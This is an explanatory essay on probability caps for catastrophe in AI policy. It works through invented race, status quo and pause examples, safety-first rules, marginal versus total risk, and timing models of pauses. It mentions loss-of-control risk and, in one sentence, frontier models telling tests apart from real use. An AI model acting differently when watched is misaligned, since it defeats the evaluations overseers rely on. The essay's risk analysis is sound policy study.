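# When every AI development path exceeds the tolerated catastrophe probability

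## How a probability cap can rule out every option

A probability cap is the highest chance of disaster that a decision-maker will accept, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The decision-maker discards every option above the limit, then picks the best of the rest. Economists and operations researchers worked out rules of this kind in the 1950s, mostly for investors and planners. More recently, people concerned about artificial intelligence have suggested similar limits for AI development, arguing that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties.

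A cap on the probability of catastrophe can rule out every option. Developers and regulators of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) can broadly speed up development, continue as they are, or pause. Each option may carry more than the tolerated probability of catastrophe, and the cap would then forbid all three. One of them will still happen, because not choosing means continuing as before.

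### An example with nothing under the cap

The cap, α, is the highest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker says it will tolerate. An option's catastrophe probability is the probability that a defined catastrophe occurs within a stated period if the decision-maker chooses that option. An option is feasible if its catastrophe probability is at most α. The cap is unreachable if no available option is feasible.

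Suppose a government caps the probability of catastrophe at 1% over 30 years, where a catastrophe means human extinction or an equally permanent collapse from any cause. Its three options are to race (accelerate AI development), keep to the status quo (continue at the present pace), or pause (halt frontier development for a time). It scores outcomes on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and a race that ends well is worth 100. The numbers below are invented.

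| Option | Catastrophe probability over 30 years | Value if no catastrophe | Expected value | Excess over the 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15% | 100 | 85 | 14 points |
| Status quo | 10% | 97 | 87.3 | 9 points |
| Pause | 6% | 90 | 84.6 | 5 points |

Racing brings the benefits of advanced AI soonest, so it has the highest value if all goes well. Expected value is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability; for racing, this is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85. The excess is how far an option's catastrophe probability is above the cap, in percentage points.

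The government's rule is then:

> choose the option x with the highest expected value, subject to P(catastrophe | x) ≤ α

Mathematicians call the second half of this a chance constraint. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) formulates the general problem as minimising a cost while some condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε. If the condition is "no catastrophe" and ε is α, this constraint is the government's cap. Geng and Xie also point out that the problem is deterministic, even though the world may be uncertain. Once the government has a catastrophe probability for each option, it only has to compare 15%, 10% and 6% with 1%.

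None of the three options meets the cap, so the feasible set is empty and there is nothing to maximise over. By convention, Geng and Xie assign an infeasible problem an optimal cost of plus infinity. This labels the failure but gives the government no guidance on what to do.

With a cap below 6%, no option is feasible and the rule gives no answer. From 6% to just under 10%, pause is the only feasible option. At 10% the status quo also becomes feasible and beats pause by 87.3 to 84.6. Race becomes feasible at 15% but still loses to the status quo. Lowering the cap from 6% to 5.9% therefore leaves a government without an instruction, though it barely changes how much risk the government will accept. The rule also ignores how far each option exceeds the cap, so with a 1% cap it treats pause, which is 5 points over, the same as race, which is 14 points over.

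### Safety-first rules that always give an answer, and some that don't

Some rules based on the chance of disaster cannot break down like this. *Safety First Programming* (Watts, Atwood and colleagues, 1989) describes the early rules of this kind. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed choosing the option with the smallest probability of income falling below some disaster level. Some option in a finite list always has the smallest probability, so Roy's rule always gives an answer, which here is to pause. Lester Telser's 1955 rule maximises expected return among the options whose probability of falling below a fixed level stays within a limit. The government's rule has the same structure. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper generalised the idea in 1959 so that a planner could attach a probability limit to many kinds of constraint, not only income.

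When a capped rule works, tightening the cap lowers the expected payoff but still leaves a plan that meets the cap. In the worked example from Watts and colleagues, a planner who accepts up to a 20% chance of income below $95,000 can expect $161,088. At 10% the expected income drops to $158,232, and at zero to $154,074. The planner can meet even the zero cap because one mix of activities never earns less than $95,000, but the government choosing an AI policy has no such mix.

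A decision-maker can keep a probability limit and avoid an empty answer by letting the definition of disaster change. In 1963, Shinji Kataoka suggested fixing the tolerated probability and looking for the highest income goal that some option has no more than that probability of missing. Watts and colleagues used this version in a simulation to avoid infeasible problems. However, it does little to help the government choose among its three policies at a tolerance of 1%. Each has more than a 1% chance of ending at 0, so the highest value any of them can secure is 0, and all three tie.

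This problem therefore arises only with rules, such as Telser's and Charnes and Cooper's, that fix both what counts as disaster and its maximum probability. One remedy, lexicographic safety first, applies such a rule if any option meets the probability limit and uses Roy's rule otherwise.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

A closely related problem arises in environmental regulation. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, regulators should avoid steps that create a risk of harm until someone has established that they are safe. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as in the Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists drew up in 1998. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option regulators have carries risks. Banning a technology creates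 risks, as do permitting it and leaving matters alone, so the principle, read literally, forbids stringent regulation, inaction and everything in between.

A numerical cap is much less exposed to Sunstein's charge of paralysis. The strong precautionary principle works roughly like a cap of zero, which rules out every option in nearly all cases because no real option has a zero chance of harm. A cap above zero tolerates small risks and paralyses only when even the safest available option exceeds α, which depends on the facts about the options. The government in the example escapes the charge with a cap of 6% but not with a cap of 1%, even if it calls the limit precise or scientific.

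Sunstein also explains why people still find the strong principle usable. They consider some of the risks and ignore the others, partly because of loss aversion (they weigh a deterioration from the present state more heavily than a forgone benefit) and partly because they believe nature is benign. He calls the failure to look at the wider effects of regulation "system neglect". An unreachable cap can look reachable for the same reason. If the government counted only catastrophes caused by AI systems it had not yet permitted, a pause might pass the 1% test easily. Counting wars, pandemics and the AI systems already in use could bring the probability back above 1%. There can be good grounds for the narrower count, for instance if a regulator has authority only over new AI models. But a regulator who uses it should not present the result as a cap on catastrophe from all sources.

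### Caps that people have proposed for AI

The strictest figure comes from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Russell compared the extinction risk that humanity would accept from artificial general intelligence with background risks such as asteroids, and put it at closer to 1 in 100 million per year. Over 30 years that comes to about 3 in 10 million, and the risk from the pause in the running example is 200,000 times that.

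According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project proposes capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur per month, as judged by third-party assessors, and gives 1% as an example. This is far more permissive than the government's 1% because it applies to a single month. Gan converts monthly hazards into a total probability by adding them to get H and then calculating 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives about 11% over one year and, if it continued that long, 97% over 30 years. The proposal concerns a shorter period. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, it takes a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Eighteen months at the limit would still add up to about 16% for a single company.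 To hold total risk to 1% over 30 years, a regulator would need a monthly limit about 360 times lower.

A third number concerns a loss that is serious but far smaller than what Russell or the AI Futures Project has in mind. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a quantitative risk tolerance as a budget that a developer may divide among different capabilities. Its example, labeled fictional, requires a level of cybersecurity that keeps the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

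These numbers are one expert's view of what people would accept, an example in a proposal, and an illustration. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier AI companies usually judge whether a risk is acceptable by using capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger specified safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based. For example, OpenAI's framework reserves its "Critical" level for capabilities that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", but does not quantify "meaningful". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 0% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms.

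Aviation regulators can set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours because they have data to check it against. For frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says such limits offer the most direct link between risk and societal impact but are hard to implement at present because reliable estimates are so difficult to produce. The estimates people do give are far above the strictest caps. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers put the odds of AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

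Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the most careful case for stating a tolerated level of risk. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, which makes it more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, so that risk thresholds inform those decisions without determining them. On this view, a cap that no option meets is still informative, because a company learns from it that all its options are riskier than it meant to accept. The cap rules out every option only if the company treats it as a binding constraint.

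Their sample threshold also differs from the government's in form. It limits how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. It therefore caps marginal risk, which is the risk one actor's choice adds to a stated baseline, while the government caps total risk, which is all the risk the world faces given that choice. A company that stops development might satisfy a cap on marginal risk even if the world's total risk is far above a cap of the government's kind.

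### Why a pause is not a zero-risk option

Putting AI development on hold can still leave the probability of catastrophe above the tolerance. In the running example, a hold leaves it at 6%, which is too high. Many people will think first of stopping when they hear that every option is too dangerous, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* requires a developer to put development on hold until it can achieve the necessary safeguards. That is sensible advice if a hold brings the risk within the tolerance.

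Some of the remaining risk comes from AI that already exists. Gan borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard comes with each move to a more powerful model, since nobody knows beforehand how the new model will behave. State hazard comes from models already in use and accumulates every month they stay in use. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. By this accounting, slowing down increases the total risk if nothing else changes, because spreading the same steps over more months adds state hazard without removing any step hazard. Delay could lower the total risk if researchers use the time for safety research that makes later models less dangerous.

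Rivals are another source of risk. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor, and that the competitor would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted frontier development. After that, the pausing country no longer controls the pace, and the developer at the front may be less careful. Background risk, the chance of catastrophe from causes such as war and engineered pandemics, also continues while advanced AI is delayed. A cap of 1% over 30 years allows only about 1 chance in 3,000 per year from all causes combined.

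*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that collects limits from other fields, disputes this last point. It argues that we face no looming existential threat that only superintelligence could avert, so our tolerance for gambling with everyone's lives should be low. This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because they think the alternative is doom, but it doesn't show that a pause meets a strict cap. Background risk could be far too small to justify a race and still use up a 1% allowance by itself.

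Gan's model shows how pressure to keep a pause short can make a risk limit unreachable. A regulator promises to cap the chance of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month and also sets a deadline, so that no capability milestone arrives more than 12 months late and a rival can't take the lead. In the calibrated scenario, the most capable model would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard without protection, so safety research has to halve that hazard nearly six times. At the assumed rate, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months that the deadline allows for development, even with every chip devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so the regulator would have to announce the cap before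 knowing whether any policy can meet it.

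## Checking that no option meets the cap

Before the government in the example gives up on its 1% cap, it should check that no option meets it. The percentages in its table depend on whose risk it counts, over what period, and how it turns uncertain evidence into one number. Its list of three options may also be incomplete. Changing any of these can bring an option under the cap, sometimes by correcting a mistake and sometimes by hiding the risk.

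### Whose risk the cap covers

A developer can meet a cap on marginal risk even when total risk is very high, and whether it does depends on the baseline. Suppose the government drops its cap on total risk and instead lets its policy add at most 1 percentage point to the catastrophe probability. It needs a baseline to measure that increase from, and any of its three options could serve as one.

| Baseline | Race adds | Status quo adds | Pause adds | Options that pass |
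|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (6%) | 9 points | 4 points | 0 | Pause |
| Status quo (10%) | 5 points | 0 | −4 points | Status quo, pause |
| Race (15%) | 0 | −5 points | −9 points | All three |

The total probabilities are still 15%, 10% and 6%. But if officials believe the world will race whatever they do, they can use racing as the baseline, and then even racing meets the cap because it adds no risk above that baseline.

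AI companies have not settled on a baseline either. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists several candidates, including human performance on the same task, the models available at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world that lacks modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

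The second of these baselines moves every time someone releases a riskier model. If a developer lets each release add at most 1 point of risk, and each adds 0.8 points, every release passes when compared with the models already on the market, but five releases raise total risk by 4 points. The second release would fail, at 1.6 points, if the baseline were the world before the first release. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. They also cite a European transport regulation under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That rule makes sense if the state of the art is acceptably safe, which is in doubt for frontier AI.

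GovAI reports that some companies go further, with frameworks that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind's framework has formally allowed the company to justify deployment by comparison with competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the framework's score for defining a risk tolerance as a result.

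A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to this with an analogy. A laboratory with poor security has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Obviously this doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. The arithmetic supports the post's verdict, but it undermines the idea of marginal risk less than the title suggests. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1.99% a month, so the first laboratory's marginal risk is still 0.99 percentage points. Marginal risk does shrink when one model can substitute for another, for instance when a criminal could get the same help from a rival's product.

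Koessler and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think a threshold should usually refer to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creates a new one, such as AI systems that escape human control. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also warn that if companies count the risk from systems they expect rivals to build, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

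Even a sound comparison can go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose parameters anyone can download. If such a model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds minimal risk. But a comparison made on release day doesn't establish how much harm the model could cause downstream.

A country can also raise the total risk by cutting its own contribution. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, but raises the chance that someone does. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when its AI models are most capable, so the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. The calibration is illustrative, so the direction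 of the effect matters more here than its size.

The government says its cap covers catastrophe from any cause, so it has to use total risk. A company that controls only its own models has a better case for using marginal risk, but it should name its baseline, keep it fixed, and publish an estimate of total risk alongside its marginal estimate.

### How long the period is

Suppose background risk is a constant 0.2% a year (an invented number, like the others in the example). The cumulative risk is 0.996% after five years and passes the 1% cap early in the sixth. It reaches 5.8% after 30 years, nearly all of the 6% that the government assigns to a pause, and just over 50% after 350 years.

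If the annual risk is constant, the total risk eventually exceeds any cap below 100%. For a small cap, the number of years this takes is roughly the cap divided by the annual risk, here 1% ÷ 0.2%, or five years. If the annual risk shrinks fast enough, the total can stay below the cap forever. For example, a background risk that started at 0.2% a year and decayed continuously at a rate of 0.2 per year would total just under 1% over all future time, within a 1% cap. So a government that adopts a very long period needs to say whether it expects the world to become safer, and why.

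Short periods have the opposite fault, because they can leave out the dangerous part. In Gan's model, the 18-month run at full speed to AI that surpasses top human experts carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, so a regulator who counted only the first 15 months would find a probability of about 29%. Similarly, a government that planned to pause development for five years and resume it immediately afterward could report a probability of 0.996% by counting only the pause.

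It is better to assess every option over the same period, one long enough to include what each option leads to, such as the restart after a pause.

### Which estimate to compare with the cap

So far each option has had a single catastrophe probability, but analysts will usually be unsure of it. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that a cautious new policy carries a 0.1% risk, but see a 10% chance that it carries an 8% risk. The mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8% = 0.89%, so the policy meets the 1% cap. If the cap instead applies to an upper bound that the analyst is 95% sure the risk doesn't exceed, the bound is 8% and the policy fails. If 85% confidence is enough, the bound drops to 0.1% and the policy passes.

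Someone who trusts the analyst's judgment should use the mean, because it is the probability of catastrophe given everything the analyst believes. An upper bound offers some protection if those beliefs are too optimistic, but it can also make a cap unreachable through ignorance alone. Research that narrows the estimate can then make the cap reachable again, even though no AI system has become safer.

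Gan's model of risk ceilings and deadlines works like an upper bound, because a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator cannot rule out. Better evidence that safety research works can therefore make an impossible guarantee possible, and it also reduces what customers have to give up.

A safety margin also makes a cap stricter. Ziosi and colleagues describe the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers to leave a margin when they apply their risk thresholds. The margin should allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes another reason for caution, which is that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the government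 required estimates to be at most half the cap, the policy with a mean of 0.89% would fail.

Disagreement among experts raises a different problem, because there is no single set of beliefs to average over. Say three experts put an option's risk at 0.2%, 0.6% and 4%. The mean, 1.6%, is above the cap, but the median, 0.6%, is below it. So is the geometric mean, about 0.8%, which forecasters sometimes prefer because one high number affects it less. Two of the three experts would approve the option, but a government that gave each expert a veto would reject it. No formula settles which method is right, but the government can choose one before it sees the numbers, so that it isn't tempted to pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

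#### Published estimates

Checking options against a cap requires a risk estimate for each option, which a single number for the overall risk from AI doesn't provide. Suppose a forecaster accepts the probabilities in the running example and thinks there is a 50% chance that the world races, 40% that it continues as now, and 10% that it pauses. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 12.1%, which isn't the risk of any of the three options. The 10% and 20% figures that Axios reported from AI researchers may well be weighted averages of this kind.

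Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% if third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both numbers are the group's judgments from a worked example, and neither path is a full pause. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also runs the model with 25%. The estimates mainly cover loss of control over AI, a narrower danger than the government's cap covers, and they apply to a different period. Still, if they are anywhere near right, a safety regime that nearly halves the risk leaves it about 39 percentage points above a 1% cap.

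*AI pause can be the best course of action*, a 2024 forum post, gives a personal estimate of 70% for AI causing ruin, and says the people whose judgment its author most respects could reasonably put it anywhere from about 15% to 90%. One person's view of what counts as reasonable is weak evidence, and a commenter on the post calls even 5% "way too high". A 1% cap might be easy to meet if the risk is far enough below 5%. But if the post's range is right, averaging the experts differently won't help, because even the lowest estimate is well above the cap.

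The post mainly argues that people spend too much time on the overall level of risk. A pause should be judged by whether it lowers the risk, so one that cut it from 5% to 4% would be worth having. Both figures exceed a 1% cap, so recording only whether each option passed would hide this difference. A government that checks its cap should therefore also record the risk estimate for each option.

### Options missing from the list

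The government has shown only that race, status quo and pause all fail, and each of these broad options can be carried out in many ways. *we need breadth first ai safety plans*, a forum post, recommends planning for a wide range of situations before going into detail on any one. It praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that works through four possible futures and lists what each would need in order to go well. According to the post, the report favours "Off Switch and Halt", which depends on the fewest conditions. Listing conditions would help the government too, because it may find that an option failed only for lack of something the government could supply.

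Choosing at random among the three existing options cannot bring the catastrophe probability below 6%, the lowest of the three, because any lottery over them gives a weighted average of their probabilities. For example, a coin toss between racing (15%) and pausing (6%) gives 10.5%. A new sequence of steps can go below 6%, because what happens later can depend on what people learn or build earlier.

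#### Conditional pauses

In a conditional pause, development continues until a test finds a specified danger, then stops until developers have dealt with it. Suppose the 15% risk of racing reflects uncertainty about what kind of system will emerge. There is an 80% chance that the system is fairly sound and carries a 2.5% risk, and a 20% chance that it has a serious flaw and carries a 65% risk. Pausing carries a 6% risk in either case. If a perfect test triggers a pause only when the flaw is present, the total risk is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 6% = 3.2%. This is about half the risk of pausing whether or not there is a flaw, but still more than three times the cap.

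The result depends heavily on how well the test detects flawed systems. If it misses a quarter of them, the government launches a flawed system 5% of the time, and the total probability of catastrophe rises to about 6.2%, slightly worse than an outright pause. The rule also assumes that someone will stop when a system fails the test.

#### Staged plans

Developers can also change the order in which they do things. *planning for extreme ai risks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lays out a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma. Until AI has sped up AI software research more than about threefold, Magma scales its capabilities aggressively and spends most of its safety resources on preparation, such as raising awareness of the risks and building extreme security. After that, it may aim for a long coordinated pause, for automating safety work as it scales, or even for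 its own destruction. The government listed racing and pausing as separate options, whereas this plan starts by moving fast and may pause later.

Gan shows how much the order can matter with a policy called learn-then-replay. A laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed. Total computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much and needs only one eighth of it, instead of one half, to reproduce the original research. It can put the rest into more safety research. The version that does this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy's guarantees to hold. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers depend on the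 AI Futures Project's judgments and on the assumption that early safety research still protects against much later models. Even so, a lottery between racing, with a 75% risk, and some other policy with a 40% risk could not bring the risk near 8%.

#### Coordinated pauses

A pause that rivals join is a different option from a unilateral one. The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines staging with coordination. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only in audited facilities.

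Gan asks how long such an agreement could last. Each country gains from a joint pause but is tempted to advance in secret, so each has to monitor the other. The agreement can hold while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating country needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. A follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months by month 24, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and in the worked example the cost becomes too high after 18.9 months.

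Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling that cost rules the agreement out from the start. Plan A calls for 60 months. The exact figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, and the model leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres. The model doesn't show that Plan A must fail, but it does suggest that the government should check how long the agreement would last before entering "coordinated pause" in its table with a low probability of catastrophe.

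### How long to wait before launching

The government can treat a pause as a delay of some chosen length, followed by the launch of a powerful AI system. Suppose launching today carries a 15% risk, the same as racing. Safety research makes this launch risk decay continuously at a rate of 0.2 per year, so it falls by about 18% each year. Background risk is 0.2% a year and ends if the launch succeeds, perhaps because advanced AI helps to prevent wars and pandemics. After a delay of T years:

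> total risk = 1 − e^(−0.002T) × (1 − 0.15 × e^(−0.2T))

The first factor after the minus sign is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting longer lowers the first but raises the second, so total risk is lowest when another year of waiting would add as much background risk as it removes in launch risk. This happens after 13.6 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.2), or about 1%.

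| Delay | Launch risk by then | Total risk, background 0.2% a year | Total risk, background 0.03% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 years | 5.5% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 13.6 years | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 years | 0.3% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 23 years | 0.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 30 years | 0.04% | 5.9% | 0.9% |

With background risk of 0.2% a year, the best delay brings total risk down to about 3.6%. That is well below the 6% of the original pause, so the longer search for options was worthwhile. It still breaks the 1% cap, and so does every other delay. (If launch risk fell by a full 20% each year, the best delay would be 12.7 years and the total 3.4%.)

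With background risk of 0.03% a year, a 23-year delay gives the lowest total risk, about 0.8%, which meets the cap. Any delay from a little over 17 years up to the full 30 also meets it. The government could also meet the cap by not launching at all within the 30 years, since background risk alone would then total 0.9%, but this calculation leaves out any risk after year 30.

For a given starting launch risk, the lowest total risk depends only on the ratio of background risk to the speed of safety progress. If launch risk starts at 15% and decays at 0.2 per year, the government can launch and meet its cap only if background risk is below about 0.037% a year. If background risk stays at 0.2% a year, launch risk would have to fall by about two thirds every year to meet the cap. Whether the cap is reachable therefore depends on two numbers that the government doesn't know well.

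### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses almost the same mathematics and recommends much shorter delays. He credits a 2021 model by D. Binder with the basic trade-off between background risk and the risk of the launch itself. The main difference is that Bostrom counts the expected remaining years of life of people alive today, while a cap on catastrophe leaves out ordinary deaths. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. A successful launch is supposed to bring medicine that extends this to about 1,400 years, so every year of delay loses far more than 0.2%.

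If launch risk starts at 15% and decays at a rate of 0.2 per year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 1.6 years, when the risk is still 10.8%. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe would wait 12 years longer, until the risk had fallen to about 1%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in whether they weigh the risk of killing everyone against the deaths of people who die while waiting and would have lived long lives after a successful launch. A probability cap limits the risk of killing everyone but doesn't account for those other deaths.

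Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching now and never, then varies the assumptions. When the starting risk is low, the best plan is usually to launch at once. Higher risk justifies a longer delay, typically a single-digit number of years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because the safety work is either soon done or too slow to be worth waiting for. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. Giving less weight to the distant future lengthens the delay if life after the launch is no better than life now, but can shorten it if that life is much better. Aversion to gambling with one's remaining years lengthens the delay somewhat.

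A more detailed version separates the time before developers have a system capable of AGI (artificial general intelligence) from the time between having it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use its help. In this model, the best policy is often to pause at that point for months or a few years, and sometimes to speed up beforehand to get there sooner. By contrast, the simple timing example assumes that a year of safety research removes the same share of the risk whenever it happens. If Bostrom is right about when safety work goes fastest, a government could get more safety from a shorter, better-timed pause.

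In another version, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a further 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. This is like the conditional pause above, but with less reliable tests. They can separate terrible systems from ones that are not obviously terrible, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk and would be no use for confirming a risk of 1%.

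#### What the models leave out

The simple timing example has one decision-maker who knows both rates, has no rivals and can launch on any date. It assumes that a successful launch ends all danger. Bostrom's models leave out future generations, and including them would probably favour more caution. The models also assume that someone can choose the launch date, though Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can. Gan's agreement model includes a rival, but it only covers catastrophe from AI, so it omits the war and pandemic risk that drives the timing example.

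Danger may also persist after the launch. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that each decide when to stop advancing. In one version of its model, the most advanced technology reached continues to pose a risk, so the chance of survival is the same as in the basic version or lower. In the timing example, a remaining risk of only 0.1% a year after the launch would raise the 30-year total risk for a 13.6-year delay from 3.6% to 5.2%.

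Rivals affect how long the government can wait. Bostrom distinguishes three ways to pause: a leading developer can use up its lead by taking extra precautions, a government can impose a moratorium, or several countries can agree on a prohibition. Bostrom finds the first relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but the leaders are only a few months ahead. A delay of 13.6 years would need an international agreement, and the longest-lasting one in Gan's example becomes too costly to police after 31.8 months. The timing example gives a total risk of 9.3% for a delay of that length. Combining two stylised models gives only a rough estimate, but the gap between 3.6% and 9.3% is large enough to take seriously.

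Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. It might come so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. It might push development into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. The pause might also become a permanent ban, or require a dangerous level of surveillance.

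The timing calculation can account for some of these failures. If a pause raised international tension enough to double background risk to 0.4% a year, the lowest achievable total risk would rise from 3.6% to 5.9%. If the pause instead drove away the best safety researchers and halved the speed of progress, the lowest total would also be 5.9%, but only after a wait of about 20 years. If both happened, it would be 8.9%, not much better than the 10% the government expects from continuing as now.

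## Choosing the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe

Suppose the government has checked its estimates and looked for better options, but race, status quo and pause all still exceed its 1% cap. The simplest fallback is to choose the option with the lowest catastrophe probability, which is the pause at 6%. Compared with the status quo, the pause lowers the catastrophe probability by 4 percentage points and expected value by 2.7 points.

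Lexicographic safety first includes this fallback. The government picks the best option within the cap if there is one, and the least risky option if there isn't. The rule therefore always selects an option, although it can be a bad one when two options are almost equally risky.

### How the rule scores options

A lexicographic rule ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. Here the first criterion is a lower probability of catastrophe, and the second is higher expected value. In its simplest form, the rule would rarely use expected value, because two options almost never have exactly the same probability of catastrophe.

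The economist James Roumasset published a discussion paper called *Lexicographic safety first* in 1971 and sets out the rule formally in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (2023). Roumasset credits another economist, José Encarnación, with the idea that makes ties common. In the mid-1960s Encarnación showed that a lexicographic ordering can include a level of safety that counts as enough, beyond which extra safety earns no credit. Each option then gets a safety score:

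> V = 1 − max(α, F)

Each option's score depends on F, its probability of disaster, and α, the cap on that probability. If F is at or below α, the score is 1 − α, so all options within the cap tie and expected value decides between them. If F is above α, the score is 1 − F, which falls as the risk rises. Any option within the cap therefore beats any option above it.

| Option | Expected value | V with a 1% cap | V with a 10% cap | V with a 15% cap |
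|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Status quo | 87.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Pause | 84.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Rule picks | | Pause | Status quo | Status quo |

Under this rule, the government chooses the pause if the cap is below 10% and the status quo if the cap is 10% or higher. Lowering the cap from 6% to 5.9% left the government without an instruction under its original rule, but now it chooses the pause at both caps.

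However, when no option meets the cap, its exact level has no effect either. A 5% cap and Russell's 1 in 100 million per year both lead to the pause, so a government can't make its choice more cautious by announcing a stricter limit. The cap matters again when some option meets it, because the government can then stop minimising risk. In the timing example with a background risk of 0.03% a year, a 23-year delay gave the lowest total risk, about 0.8%, but a delay of a little over 17 years was enough to meet the 1% cap. Roy's rule, which always minimises the chance of disaster, would require the full 23-year wait. Lexicographic safety first would allow a launch about six years earlier if the benefits of launching early gave it a higher expected value.

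### Farmers with no safe technique

Roumasset wanted a rule for poor farmers, who may have no technique that is safe enough. In that case, a chance constraint cannot rank the techniques, but the farmer still has to plant something. Disaster here means an income so low that the family suffers lasting damage. For instance, a family that has to sell its water buffalo may be unable to prepare its land, and may then have to sell the land or give up the right to farm it.

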